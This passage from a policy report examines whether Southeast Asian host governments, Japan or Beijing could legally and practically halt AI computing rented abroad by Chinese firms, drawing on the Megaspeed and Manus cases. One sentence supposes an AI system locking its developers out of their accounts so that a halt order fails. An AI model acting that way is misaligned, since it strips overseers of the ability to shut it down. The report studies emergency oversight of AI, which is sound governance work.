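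Cutting off utilities may become a less effective way to stop a data center. Malaysia now requires operators of new sites to show that they have their own power and water before connecting to the grid, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). The requirement protects households from shortages, but a site that can supply itself can also keep running after the utility disconnects it.

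#### What Malaysian officials know about tenants

Malaysian officials know much more about the data centers than about their customers. The deputy prime minister said in The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026) that data centers drew 1,374 megawatts in August 2026, or 58.5% of their contracted power. But Teoh reports that Malaysian rules don't require data centers to reveal their end users. Companies in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1,400 megawatts of capacity serves Chinese customers.

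MIDA has some records of tenants. MITI used them to show that PT Megaspeed International, which Washington had listed at a Malaysian address, was neither an operator nor a tenant in the country. A tenant there is probably a company that leases space in a data hall, as Speedmatrix does from YTL. Alibaba instead rents computing power from Megaspeed, so even accurate records may not include Alibaba.

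The government may soon collect more information. On 12 November 2026, Johari said it was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build a data center would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips they planned to bring in. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that the economy ministry has announced a separate Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill and expects to put it before the cabinet in 2027. That bill is mainly about energy, water and benefits for the local economy. It isn't clear whether the two proposals will become one law.

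Malaysian officials plan to check declared chips against each site's electricity use to stop operators from quietly sending the chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points to two weaknesses: chips' power draw varies in practice, and the plan lacks physical audits. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers at full load need about 10 megawatts. If 200 servers disappeared and the rest ran at full load, the meter reading would be the same as for all 1,000 at 80% load.

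The proposal would only partly prepare officials for an emergency halt. They would know where the large clusters were and whom to call. But as Johari described the proposal, they would not learn who was renting the chips or what for, and he mentioned no power to order a shutdown.

### Singapore

Singapore would have good legal grounds to stop a data center if an AI system there were attacking computers. Under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, a minister can sign a certificate directing any person or organisation to act against a serious and imminent threat to national security, public safety or essential services. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who leads the government's cybersecurity agency, can also order people to stop specified activities on a computer affected by a serious incident.

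Both powers deal with threats to computers. If a model were helping someone make a pathogen, or if developers merely feared what a training run would produce, the government would find it harder to show that any computer was under threat, and would then need another law. The *Electricity Act 2001* includes a power to cut off supply in an emergency, but the Act is about running the electricity system.

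Singapore's strategic goods law has the same limit as Malaysia's. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which Singapore Customs enforces, covers exports, transit, brokering and technology transfer, but not the use of servers already in the country. Customs officers can hold a shipment at the port, and police can seize computers as evidence of a crime. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that officials said might contain Nvidia chips, alleging that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use them. Because fraud is a crime under Singapore's own law, the prosecutors did not have to enforce American export law.

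On 7 October 2026, the Parliament of Singapore passed a law about data centers themselves, the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). It creates two licences, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) will issue. One is for data centers designed to supply at least 3 megawatts to their computers. The other is for larger data centers and cloud companies that many businesses depend on. Lee (2026) explains in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that the thresholds for this second licence are 10 megawatts of capacity or average annual revenue of S$100 million from users in Singapore. About two thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers will need it. The law takes effect on a date the minister chooses, and officials were still working out the details when Parliament passed it.

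The new law contains an emergency power, but its purpose is to keep major services running. Under section 18, the minister can give orders to any person when a threat to the continuous provision of a major service endangers the country. Anyone who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The minister could, for example, order an operator to fight off hackers to keep a cloud service running. Ordering the shutdown of a service that was working properly would contradict the section's purpose.

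IMDA's ordinary powers come closer to allowing a halt. It can refuse to renew the larger licence if renewal might threaten national security, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* notes that the draft bill also let it suspend or revoke licences. But the penalty for providing a major service without a licence is a fine of up to S$100,000, plus S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. The daily fine comes to about S$300,000 a month, less than 2% of what Apex's monthly agreements with Megaspeed were worth in late 2024. A company could pay the fines and keep operating, so IMDA would need the police or the building's owner to stop the machines.

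The new law also would not give the government a record of who uses which chips, because the bill's licensing provisions do not create a list of each operator's tenants or their training runs. Data center operators must report changes in their ownership, which would help officials spot a Chinese parent company. IMDA can demand information to check whether a company needs a licence or follows the rules. A data center that a company runs only for itself does not need the larger licence, so a developer training models in its own building might need only the smaller one, whose main duties concern energy use.

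Singapore's control over companies may matter more than its control over buildings. Apex and Megaspeed signed their contract in Singapore, though much of the hardware is in Malaysia. Singapore's police can question the managers and its courts can give them orders, and they could then tell their Malaysian staff to shut the cluster down. This is slower than entering the data hall directly, and it works only if the managers still control the subsidiary.

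### Thailand, Indonesia and Japan

The other three host states could also stop a data center, mostly under laws about cyberattacks, business licences or national emergencies.

| Host state | Power and ground | Who would sign | Does the government know which tenants use which chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Cybersecurity Act 2019, for serious threats to computer systems; Emergency Decree 2005, for wider dangers | A national cybersecurity committee, normally with a court's permission; the prime minister | Probably not. Investment applications describe projects, not later customers |
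| Indonesia | Business licensing rules, if the operator breaks them; an emergency regulation, for any urgent need | The ministry that oversees the licence; the president | Only in part. Online services must register, but not each customer's chips |
| Japan | Police law as amended in 2025, for computers used in serious cyberattacks | Police, normally with an independent commission's approval | Probably not |

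Thailand froze approvals for new data center projects in 2026 while it developed national standards, according to Lee. The freeze affects future clusters, but the "party in Thailand" that a White House official accused of serving Moonshot would already have its machines. The cybersecurity law is better suited to existing machines, and in a crisis Thai officials can act first and go to the court afterwards.

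The Indonesian government has leverage over INF Tech's rented chips because their owner, Indosat, needs government licences for its mobile network. Indosat would be unlikely to risk those licences for one customer with 32 racks. Blocking online services, the government's best-known power over online companies, would not stop a training run, because it cuts off users in Indonesia but leaves the servers running. The communications ministry used this power in July 2022 against PayPal, Yahoo and the games service Steam, which had failed to register.

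Japan's 2025 amendments come closest to a power over dangerous computing itself. If someone is using a computer in an attack that could seriously harm people or property, police can tell whoever manages the computer to stop the attack, or they can neutralise the machine themselves. The power applies only to attacks already under way or about to start, so it wouldn't cover a worrying training run. Japan also passed an AI law in 2025 that lets the government investigate misuse and give advice, but it has no penalties.

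In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's economy ministry used a utility law to order large electricity users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak consumption by 15%. It could give that order because electricity was short. Without a shortage, the ministry would have trouble using the same law against Tencent's rented cluster in Osaka.

### Evidence that other governments hold

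Host governments lack information more than they lack legal power. A minister can stretch an emergency law if the danger is clear, but people outside the government will probably see the first signs. The tenant's engineers might notice them in the training run, an American intelligence agency might intercept a message about them, or a company under attack might trace the traffic to Johor. Someone would then have to convince the Malaysian government that the danger is real.

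The Megaspeed affair shows how relying on the host government can fail. Johari said on 10 November 2026 that Malaysia was not investigating Speedmatrix because it had no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", Teoh reports. Three days later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, and that Malaysia would cooperate. The US government had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 and Singapore had been investigating it since 2025, but Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts.

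A defender of the host's authority could reply that governments guard evidence in a smuggling case because they want to prosecute someone, and that in an AI emergency Washington would probably share what it knew because it would want the machines off. But American officials might still have to declassify intelligence first, and Malaysian officials would have to decide whether to believe it. Singapore and Japan have AI safety institutes whose staff could help judge a technical claim, but Malaysia's National AI Office, which opened in December 2024, works mainly on policy and on getting businesses to use AI.

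Companies hold some of the most useful information. Nvidia requires its cloud partners, which include YTL, to tell it something about their customers and to keep Chinese business below half of their services. Nvidia, an American company, may therefore know more about who uses a Malaysian cluster than the Malaysian government does. Malaysian officials could demand the same information from the operator, and they already make what MITI calls verification visits to data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant. They could count servers there, but they would need the operator's records to match the servers to a customer.

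A host government that can't identify the servers Chinese companies rent can still shut down the whole building, but the less it knows, the more it has to switch off. If half of Malaysia's capacity really serves Chinese customers, an order against every data center would disrupt just as much business for other customers, including Malaysian banks and shops. Officials facing that choice might well wait for better information.

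The view also overstates the host government's role if it means that nobody else can stop the machines. An operator or tenant may be able to stop them from abroad without asking the host. The host government is needed only when the people who control the machines refuse to act.

The host government would have more trouble reversing a shutdown it opposed. A Malaysian court could order Oracle's local subsidiary to restore ByteDance's service, much as a French court kept Fruehauf's trailers in production in 1965. But Fruehauf's French factory had the workers and tools to finish the trailers. A cluster needs passwords, software and engineers, and if Oracle kept those in Texas, police could take control of the building in Johor and still be unable to run the machines.

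## The view that Beijing could order a halt through the parent companies

ByteDance's engineers can stop a training run in Johor from their desks in Beijing. They don't need the operator's help or the Malaysian government's permission, because a tenant controls its own programs. If Chinese regulators can make the company stop the run, they can halt it without access to the data center.

A company that rents a whole cluster often runs its own scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. An engineer with the right password can cancel a training job, and the scheduler then stops it on every server, normally within minutes. ByteDance also knows what each job is for, so it could stop one dangerous run and keep TikTok going, whereas the operator might have to switch off both.

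An order to the parent company could also apply in every country at once. If Malaysia closed a cluster, the tenant could resume the run in Indonesia or China from a checkpoint, but Beijing could forbid the company to resume it anywhere. The order could apply regardless of who made the chips or whether the cluster was exempt from the American remote access rule. Because the cluster that ByteDance shares with Oracle may account for more than half of all Chinese rentals, an order to ByteDance alone could affect most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

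### How Chinese authority reaches a foreign subsidiary

The parent companies of these groups are often incorporated outside China. ByteDance Ltd. is a Cayman Islands company, as Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out, and so is Alibaba's listed parent. Beijing's power over the groups comes from what they keep in China, above all their main businesses and the executives and engineers who run them.

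Regulators used that power quickly against Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company with a Cayman parent. Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had suggested a delay. Two days later the CAC stopped Didi from signing up new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the main app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year.

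Regulators often direct companies without a formal order. They summon executives to a meeting or give "window guidance", an unpublished instruction to a company. A state-backed fund has also owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese operating company since 2021 and appoints a director, which gives regulators a representative inside the company. Informal instructions suit an emergency because an official can give one by telephone without first finding a legal ground. But foreign governments can't easily confirm that the official gave the instruction or that the company obeyed it.

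Written law gives Beijing less direct support for ordering a halt abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators act against services offered to the public in China, but they exempt development work that doesn't provide such services. A training run in Johor would probably be exempt until the company released the model to Chinese users.

The Data Security Law of 2021 provides for security reviews of data handling and controls the transfer of "important data" abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could use the law to stop a company from copying Chinese users' conversations to a foreign cluster. That might delay a future training run, but it would not stop one that already had its data.

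Technology export rules have a similar limit. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, and ByteDance said it would comply. But the list doesn't cover all AI. Chambers notes that the entry for technologies such as speech recognition applies only to those designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Even if sending a program from Hangzhou to Johor required an export licence, refusing the licence would not stop a copy already running in Johor.

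Chinese regulators also review Chinese companies' investments abroad. They could hold up money for a new subsidiary or a large deposit with a neocloud, much as Washington can hold up new chips. To stop a computing job already under way, they would have to rely on the parent company's fear of disobeying them.

### The instructions on buying Nvidia chips

In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands and had begun tests with Nvidia's server suppliers. The companies told the suppliers to stop after hearing from the regulator, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources. The CAC did not announce the instruction. It had acted more openly in July, when it summoned Nvidia to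 explain alleged security risks in the H20, another chip for China.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with these reports. It sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter ending in April 2025 but only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October, although the US government had begun to license sales again in August. Nvidia's finance chief said large orders had not materialised and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. The fall therefore had more than one cause, but companies that badly wanted Nvidia chips had largely stopped buying them legally.

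Beijing later showed that it could lift a restriction for particular companies. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had been told to block Nvidia's H200 chips. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first purchases, by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

These instructions applied to purchases for use in China, and the companies went on renting Nvidia chips elsewhere. In November 2026 a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve more capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The episode is good evidence that Beijing can make the largest tenants give up computing power they want. But cancelling an order for chips is easier than interrupting a service with millions of users, and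 Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered a company to stop a job on a foreign cluster.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Manus case tested Beijing's power over a company that had left China. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. By December it had 105 employees, all in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

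On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. On 8 January, China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment.

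The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, then summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing in March. Officials questioned them and told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance and not a formal exit ban, Chambers notes, and the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the restriction's legal status is uncertain. In both accounts, the founders were in China, where officials could restrict their travel, because they had come when summoned.

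On 27 April, the commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. In its one-sentence decision, the commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". Chinese law does not allow appeals against such decisions.

Chambers considers only one legal basis confirmed, China's security review of foreign investment. The decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than the Singapore company that Meta had bought. Chambers infers that officials treated the product, technology and team as one continuing business with its origins in China. The American law firm O'Melveny reads the wording similarly and warns that moving abroad does not exempt a company whose founders, core technology or research remain connected to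 China.

Meta complied, but it took months. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that on 11 August Manus told users it was returning to independent operation and would delete data that certain users had generated since the acquisition. Those users had until 23 August to make backups. The founders regained control, but it was still unclear who would own the shares, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

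Beijing therefore got an American buyer and a Singapore company to comply with its order. Meta probably had commercial reasons to comply, since advertisers in China brought it about $18 billion in revenue in 2024. But Beijing never asked Manus to switch anything off. Users whose data was not affected could keep using the service during the separation, and Manus did not resume independent operation until about four months after the order. The founders' response to the summons is more relevant to an emergency halt than the legal decision is, because people who control a company can also tell its engineers to stop a job.

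### Laws that could forbid a company to obey a foreign halt

Beijing could use the same control over parent companies to keep a computing job running. Since 2021 it has adopted laws to counter foreign sanctions and export controls, and some of them could prevent a Chinese tenant from cooperating with Washington.

| Law | What it forbids | Limit in an emergency halt |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules, January 2021 | Obeying a foreign law that restricts Chinese companies' trade with third countries, once the Commerce Ministry issues an order | Aimed at laws such as American export controls, not at a host state's control of its own territory |
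| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Carrying out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese people or organisations | The restriction must be discriminatory |
| Data Security Law, article 36, in force since September 2021 | Giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China without approval | Does not cover records stored abroad |
| State Council Decree 835, April 2026 | Carrying out a foreign measure that Beijing has declared improper | Administrative penalties require a further order |

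The blocking rules closely fit the rental business because they apply when a foreign law improperly restricts normal business between a Chinese company and a company in a third country, such as Alibaba's contract with Megaspeed in Singapore. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the Commerce Ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then issue a prohibition order, which forbids complying with the foreign law. A company may ask for an exemption. The ministry normally has 30 days to decide but is supposed to act promptly in urgent cases.

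The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows Beijing to punish people and organisations that help to make or carry out discriminatory restrictions. It can also punish their close relatives and the senior managers of organisations on its countermeasures list. The implementing rules of March 2025 list assets that officials may freeze, including shares, intellectual property and money that customers owe. If Oracle cut off ByteDance on Washington's orders, Beijing could try to freeze any rent ByteDance still owed. That would be easier if a company in China owed the money than if a subsidiary in Singapore did.

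Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers only data stored in China. It would prevent engineers in Hangzhou from sending the American authorities training records stored on a server in China. It would not stop the Malaysian operator from handing over records stored on the rented cluster in Malaysia. But the most useful documents, such as the team's safety tests and its plans for the model, may well be in Hangzhou. A company that violates the article can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and may lose its business licence.

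#### The decree of April 2026

The newest of these laws is Decree 835, which the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted on 7 April 2026 and published six days later. In *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis finds few entirely new ideas in the decree. It mainly organises and extends tools that China had been building since 2020. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the decree also applies to organisations outside China that carry out, or help carry out, foreign measures.

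Officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by considering whether the foreign government has an appropriate connection with the conduct it is trying to control. They may then announce their finding, after which nobody may carry out the measure without permission. The decree lets officials inspect a suspected company's premises, copy its records and order it to change its conduct, according to the text in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*.

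Two lawyers at Global Law Office explain in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) that a company faces administrative penalties only if it disobeys a prohibition order addressed to it, which is separate from the finding officials announce. These penalties include fines and limits on trade, data transfers and travel. Chinese companies harmed by the company's compliance can sue it in a Chinese court before any penalties apply.

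The lawyers add that the Commerce Ministry is still the first to handle restrictions on Chinese trade with third countries, under the 2021 blocking rules. Those rules may therefore matter more than the new decree for a rented cluster in Malaysia.

The ministry has shown that it will use these rules. On 2 May 2026 it forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. This was the first such order, and it came more than five years after the rules took effect. Washington had imposed some of the sanctions in 2025, so the ministry did not respond to those immediately.

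#### Beijing's response to the remote access rule

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its remote access rule, China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry complained that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, wording very close to that of the 2021 blocking rules.

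According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for the kind of foreign law that Decree 835 targets. Neither ministry announced a prohibition order. As far as these statements went, Chinese tenants were still free to give an operator the ownership details it needed for an American licence, though a later order could make that illegal.

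#### What a prohibition order could prevent

A prohibition order would be most effective against a halt that needed the tenant's help. Beijing could forbid ByteDance to cancel a run, identify the servers involved or delete its checkpoints at Washington's request. The order would make no difference if Oracle cut the power itself, because Oracle would not need ByteDance's cooperation, though Beijing could punish Oracle afterwards.

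These laws are harder to apply to an order from the Malaysian government. A government that closes a data center on its own territory is not applying its law abroad, so the tenant could probably obey without breaking the blocking rules. Beijing might still argue that an order against Chinese tenants alone was discriminatory, or that Malaysia was carrying out an American measure. Either argument would be much harder to make against an order that stopped every dangerous run, whatever the tenant's nationality.

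### Machines, founders and customers outside Beijing's reach

Beijing can stop work on a rented cluster only if the tenant can, because a non-Chinese operator doesn't answer to Chinese regulators. If hackers had taken over ByteDance's accounts, for example, or the AI system had locked its developers out of them, an order to ByteDance would not stop the job.

ByteDance could then ask the operator to cut the power to ByteDance's servers. A neocloud would have little reason to refuse a large customer that wanted its own machines switched off, especially if the customer agreed to keep paying. Beijing could therefore get some physical shutdowns by having the customer ask the operator. But the operator would have to cooperate, and Chinese officials could not enter the building to check that the servers were off.

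Alibaba holds a pledge over some of Megaspeed's equipment, which gives it more influence than an ordinary customer would have. But the pledge secures a debt and does not entitle Alibaba to switch off servers whenever it likes.

Beijing's control over a company weakens gradually as the company moves abroad. Moonshot and INF Tech have their headquarters and staff in China, so officials can summon the people who hold the passwords. Manus had no declared staff in China by the end of 2025, so officials had to work through founders who were willing to travel. If a founder had stayed in Singapore, Beijing could still have put pressure on them through relatives, former colleagues or property in China, but it could not have made the Singapore police arrest them for ignoring a summons from a Chinese planning agency.

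Under Decree 835, China claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with the country. That could cover a company run by Chinese founders on technology first developed in Beijing. The claim gives Chinese officials a reason to issue an order, but no way to enforce it against someone with no remaining business, family or assets in China.

In an overseas cloud region, the Chinese company may itself be the operator. Alibaba Cloud could close a customer's account in Singapore or switch off the servers it controls, and Beijing could order Alibaba's executives in Hangzhou to have either done. But if the customer were an Indonesian bank, Beijing would have no direct authority over it, and Alibaba might not know what the bank was running. Once Singapore's new digital infrastructure law is in force, a minister there could also give local staff a conflicting order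 to keep the service running.

Alibaba can see more of what customers are doing when they send questions to a Qwen model that Alibaba runs itself, and it could withdraw that model from customers in every country. But Alibaba has also published the weights of many Qwen models for anyone to download. A Malaysian company that runs one of them on a neocloud's servers is neither Alibaba's customer nor under Beijing's authority, so only the company itself, the neocloud or the Malaysian government could stop it.

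## Whether host governments would carry out a halt

No host government has yet faced a request to stop dangerous AI computing. The closest thing to a test came in November 2026, when the United States restricted rentals to Chinese companies and put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia's government told data center operators to follow the American rule and advised them to drop the seven companies. Neither Malaysia nor any other host government publicly ordered an operator to switch off a server.

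### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's position changed within eight days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government was not investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Three days later his ministry, MITI, denied that it had cleared the company. Teoh reports that MITI said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. By 18 November, Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix.

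On 18 November, the day before the remote access rule took effect, Johari told Reuters that data center operators should comply with it. He said the rule would give investors and partners "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He was apparently in China at the time, since The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported his remarks from Shenzhen.

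Johari was more guarded with Malaysian reporters. He said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treated data centers that provide services to third parties, as those renting out computing power do. The government would notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington communicated its requirements. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally and "cannot simply accuse". Officials would need to know who had done it and see the shipping manifests before they could proceed.

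Malaysia has not always been so willing to comply with American restrictions. In May 2024, US Treasury officials visited Kuala Lumpur to discuss Iranian oil, and the home minister told them that Malaysia recognised only sanctions imposed by the United Nations Security Council. In 2026, Johari did not claim that the American chip rule had legal force in Malaysia either. He seems to have regarded compliance as one of the conditions for getting American chips. That gives operators a reason to comply when they are ordering new chips, but less reason to switch off chips they already have.

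MITI responded to the Entity List announcement within a day. On 24 November it said that MIDA, its investment agency, would notify all operators that they should not host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies.

Reports differ on whether this was an order. The headline of Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls it one, but the article describes a notice. Tan writes that MIDA would "advise" operators. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) also describes advice, as does Bakri's *Elak beri sewa ruang kepada tujuh syarikat disenarai hitam AS* (2026), which uses the Malay word *dinasihatkan* ("advised"). None of these reports mentions a law that required operators to obey or a penalty for refusing. MITI threatened action against anyone who had broken the law, but it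 did not say that leasing a hall to a blacklisted company was illegal.

It was therefore almost certainly advice, though operators had reason to take it seriously because it came from the agency that approves their projects and tax incentives. MITI could act quickly because Washington had published the names and MITI did not have to prove anything to advise operators. Malaysian officials would need a legal ground to force an operator to shut down a cluster, and probably also the kind of evidence Johari said he lacked.

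Washington also mistakenly listed PT Megaspeed International at a Malaysian address. Tan reports that the company is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Such an error is easy to correct on a blacklist, but in an emergency it could send a halt request to the wrong government and waste hours.

### What the landlords did

DayOne, a landlord, took the clearest action against Megaspeed after the listing. It began contacting its lenders on 24 November and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, within 90 days, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough for about 12,000 to 22,000 H100-equivalents at the densities Epoch AI estimated for DayOne's Johor campus. That is 1% to 2% of the computing power that Chinese companies probably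 rent abroad.

The report relies on unnamed sources and does not mention anyone switching off servers. Speedmatrix could keep running the servers during the 90 days or move them to another building. But Malaysian landlords who follow MIDA's advice would refuse to house them, and sending them abroad might require a Malaysian export permit. The servers could therefore be idle in early 2027, about three months after the government gave its advice.

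Even then, MIDA's advice might not be why DayOne cut ties with Megaspeed. DayOne started calling lenders the same day MITI issued its statement, and it had a commercial motive. Its planned US share sale was on hold, and it needed to cut its links with Megaspeed to make investors reconsider, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed in February, nine months before the Malaysian government advised anyone to do so. These cases are better evidence of American influence over lenders and investors than of the host government's influence over landlords.

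YTL has more at stake because its agreement with Speedmatrix covers 96 megawatts and is worth about $128 million a year. SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reported on 21 November that YTL Power, the group's listed utility company, said it complied with Malaysian laws and US trade controls and that the American curbs did not affect its data centers. YTL Power made that statement before MIDA gave its advice. By early December, there was no public sign that YTL had ended the lease.

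### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Singapore has worked directly with American investigators since at least June 2025, when they visited Megaspeed together. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that both countries' investigations were still under way on 24 November 2026. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that month that Singapore was working with the United States to enforce chip export controls, although Singaporean authorities had complained on 12 November of little American help.

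Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that Singapore had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use their association with it to evade them. Its police would probably help with an emergency halt if they had evidence of a cyberattack or another crime under Singaporean law. The Megaspeed investigation has lasted more than a year and has not required the police to stop a running computer, so it gives little idea of how quickly they would act.

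Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at the request of the United States and found unused racks but no Nvidia chips, the Hindustan Times reported. Indonesia therefore seems willing to search a company's premises at a foreign government's request, but the raid didn't show whether it would shut down running computers, since there were none there.

A host government that acts on a US request can later lose in court. In February 2018, Indonesian police seized the yacht *Equanimity* off Bali at the request of the FBI, which believed its owner had bought it with money stolen from a Malaysian state fund. A Jakarta court ruled the seizure unlawful about seven weeks later. A ruling that late would not have prevented an emergency halt, but it might make officials hesitate the next time the United States asked.

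Thailand's government does not appear to have taken a public position on the remote access rule by early December, although Washington had listed Megaspeed's Thai company. It has, however, cut off electricity quickly under foreign pressure. After criminals abducted a Chinese actor in January 2025, China pressed Thailand to act against scam centers just across the border in Myanmar. Thailand's National Security Council decided on 4 February to stop supplying electricity to five border areas, and the utility cut the power the next morning. The cut involved about 20 megawatts, similar to the amount in Speedmatrix's contract with DayOne. Many of the scam centers had generators and kept working.

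Brazil also does not appear to have said whether its operators should follow the rule. None of the large Chinese rentals with a published size is in Brazil, but ByteDance announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais, about $38 billion, in a data center in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Brazil has resisted strong American pressure before. In July 2025, President Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, partly to stop the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted him that September. A Brazilian government would probably not shut down a large data center just because the United States threatened its trade.

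### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia has the most to lose from a halt because it probably hosts most of the known Chinese rentals. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 86 data center and cloud computing projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), according to Mustaffa. That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved. In 2021, data centers accounted for RM1.25 billion, or 0.4%.

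The boom may have been slowing before Washington acted. According to Teoh, data centers made up 43.9% of approvals, or RM95.8 billion, in the first half of 2026. If MIDA counted both periods the same way, they made up about RM28 billion in the third quarter, or 21% of that quarter's approvals. These figures measure approved plans, and companies may never spend some of the money.

American companies have more planned investment at stake than Chinese ones. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about RM60 billion across all industries, while China and Singapore contributed around RM38 billion each. But an investor's nationality is a poor guide to who will use a data center. ByteDance was the largest customer of Singapore-based DayOne in mid-2025, and it is one of the major cloud customers of Oracle, an American company. Stopping Chinese companies'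 computing would therefore hurt Singaporean and American investors too.

Malaysia also depends on Washington for future chips. Of the 117 approved projects, 62 were not yet operating in November 2026, and many will need advanced chips. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need an American licence to import these chips. If Malaysia defied Washington over one cluster, it could put dozens of unfinished projects at risk.

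The threatened penalties go beyond chips. Washington has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules, and Malaysia exported almost RM200 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. According to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026), US lawmakers also want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill. But Washington made these threats over evasion, and it has not said that it would punish a government for refusing to carry out an emergency halt.

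Lenders reacted to the American measures before most governments did. On 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, banking executives told Teoh that about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. One executive said that once Washington begins to investigate a company, "no lender will touch you". US banks had already tightened the terms of loans to Bridge's Malaysian data center after Bridge removed Megaspeed.

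YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week after 10 November as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. A Malaysian minister therefore has domestic reasons to show that the industry follows American rules.

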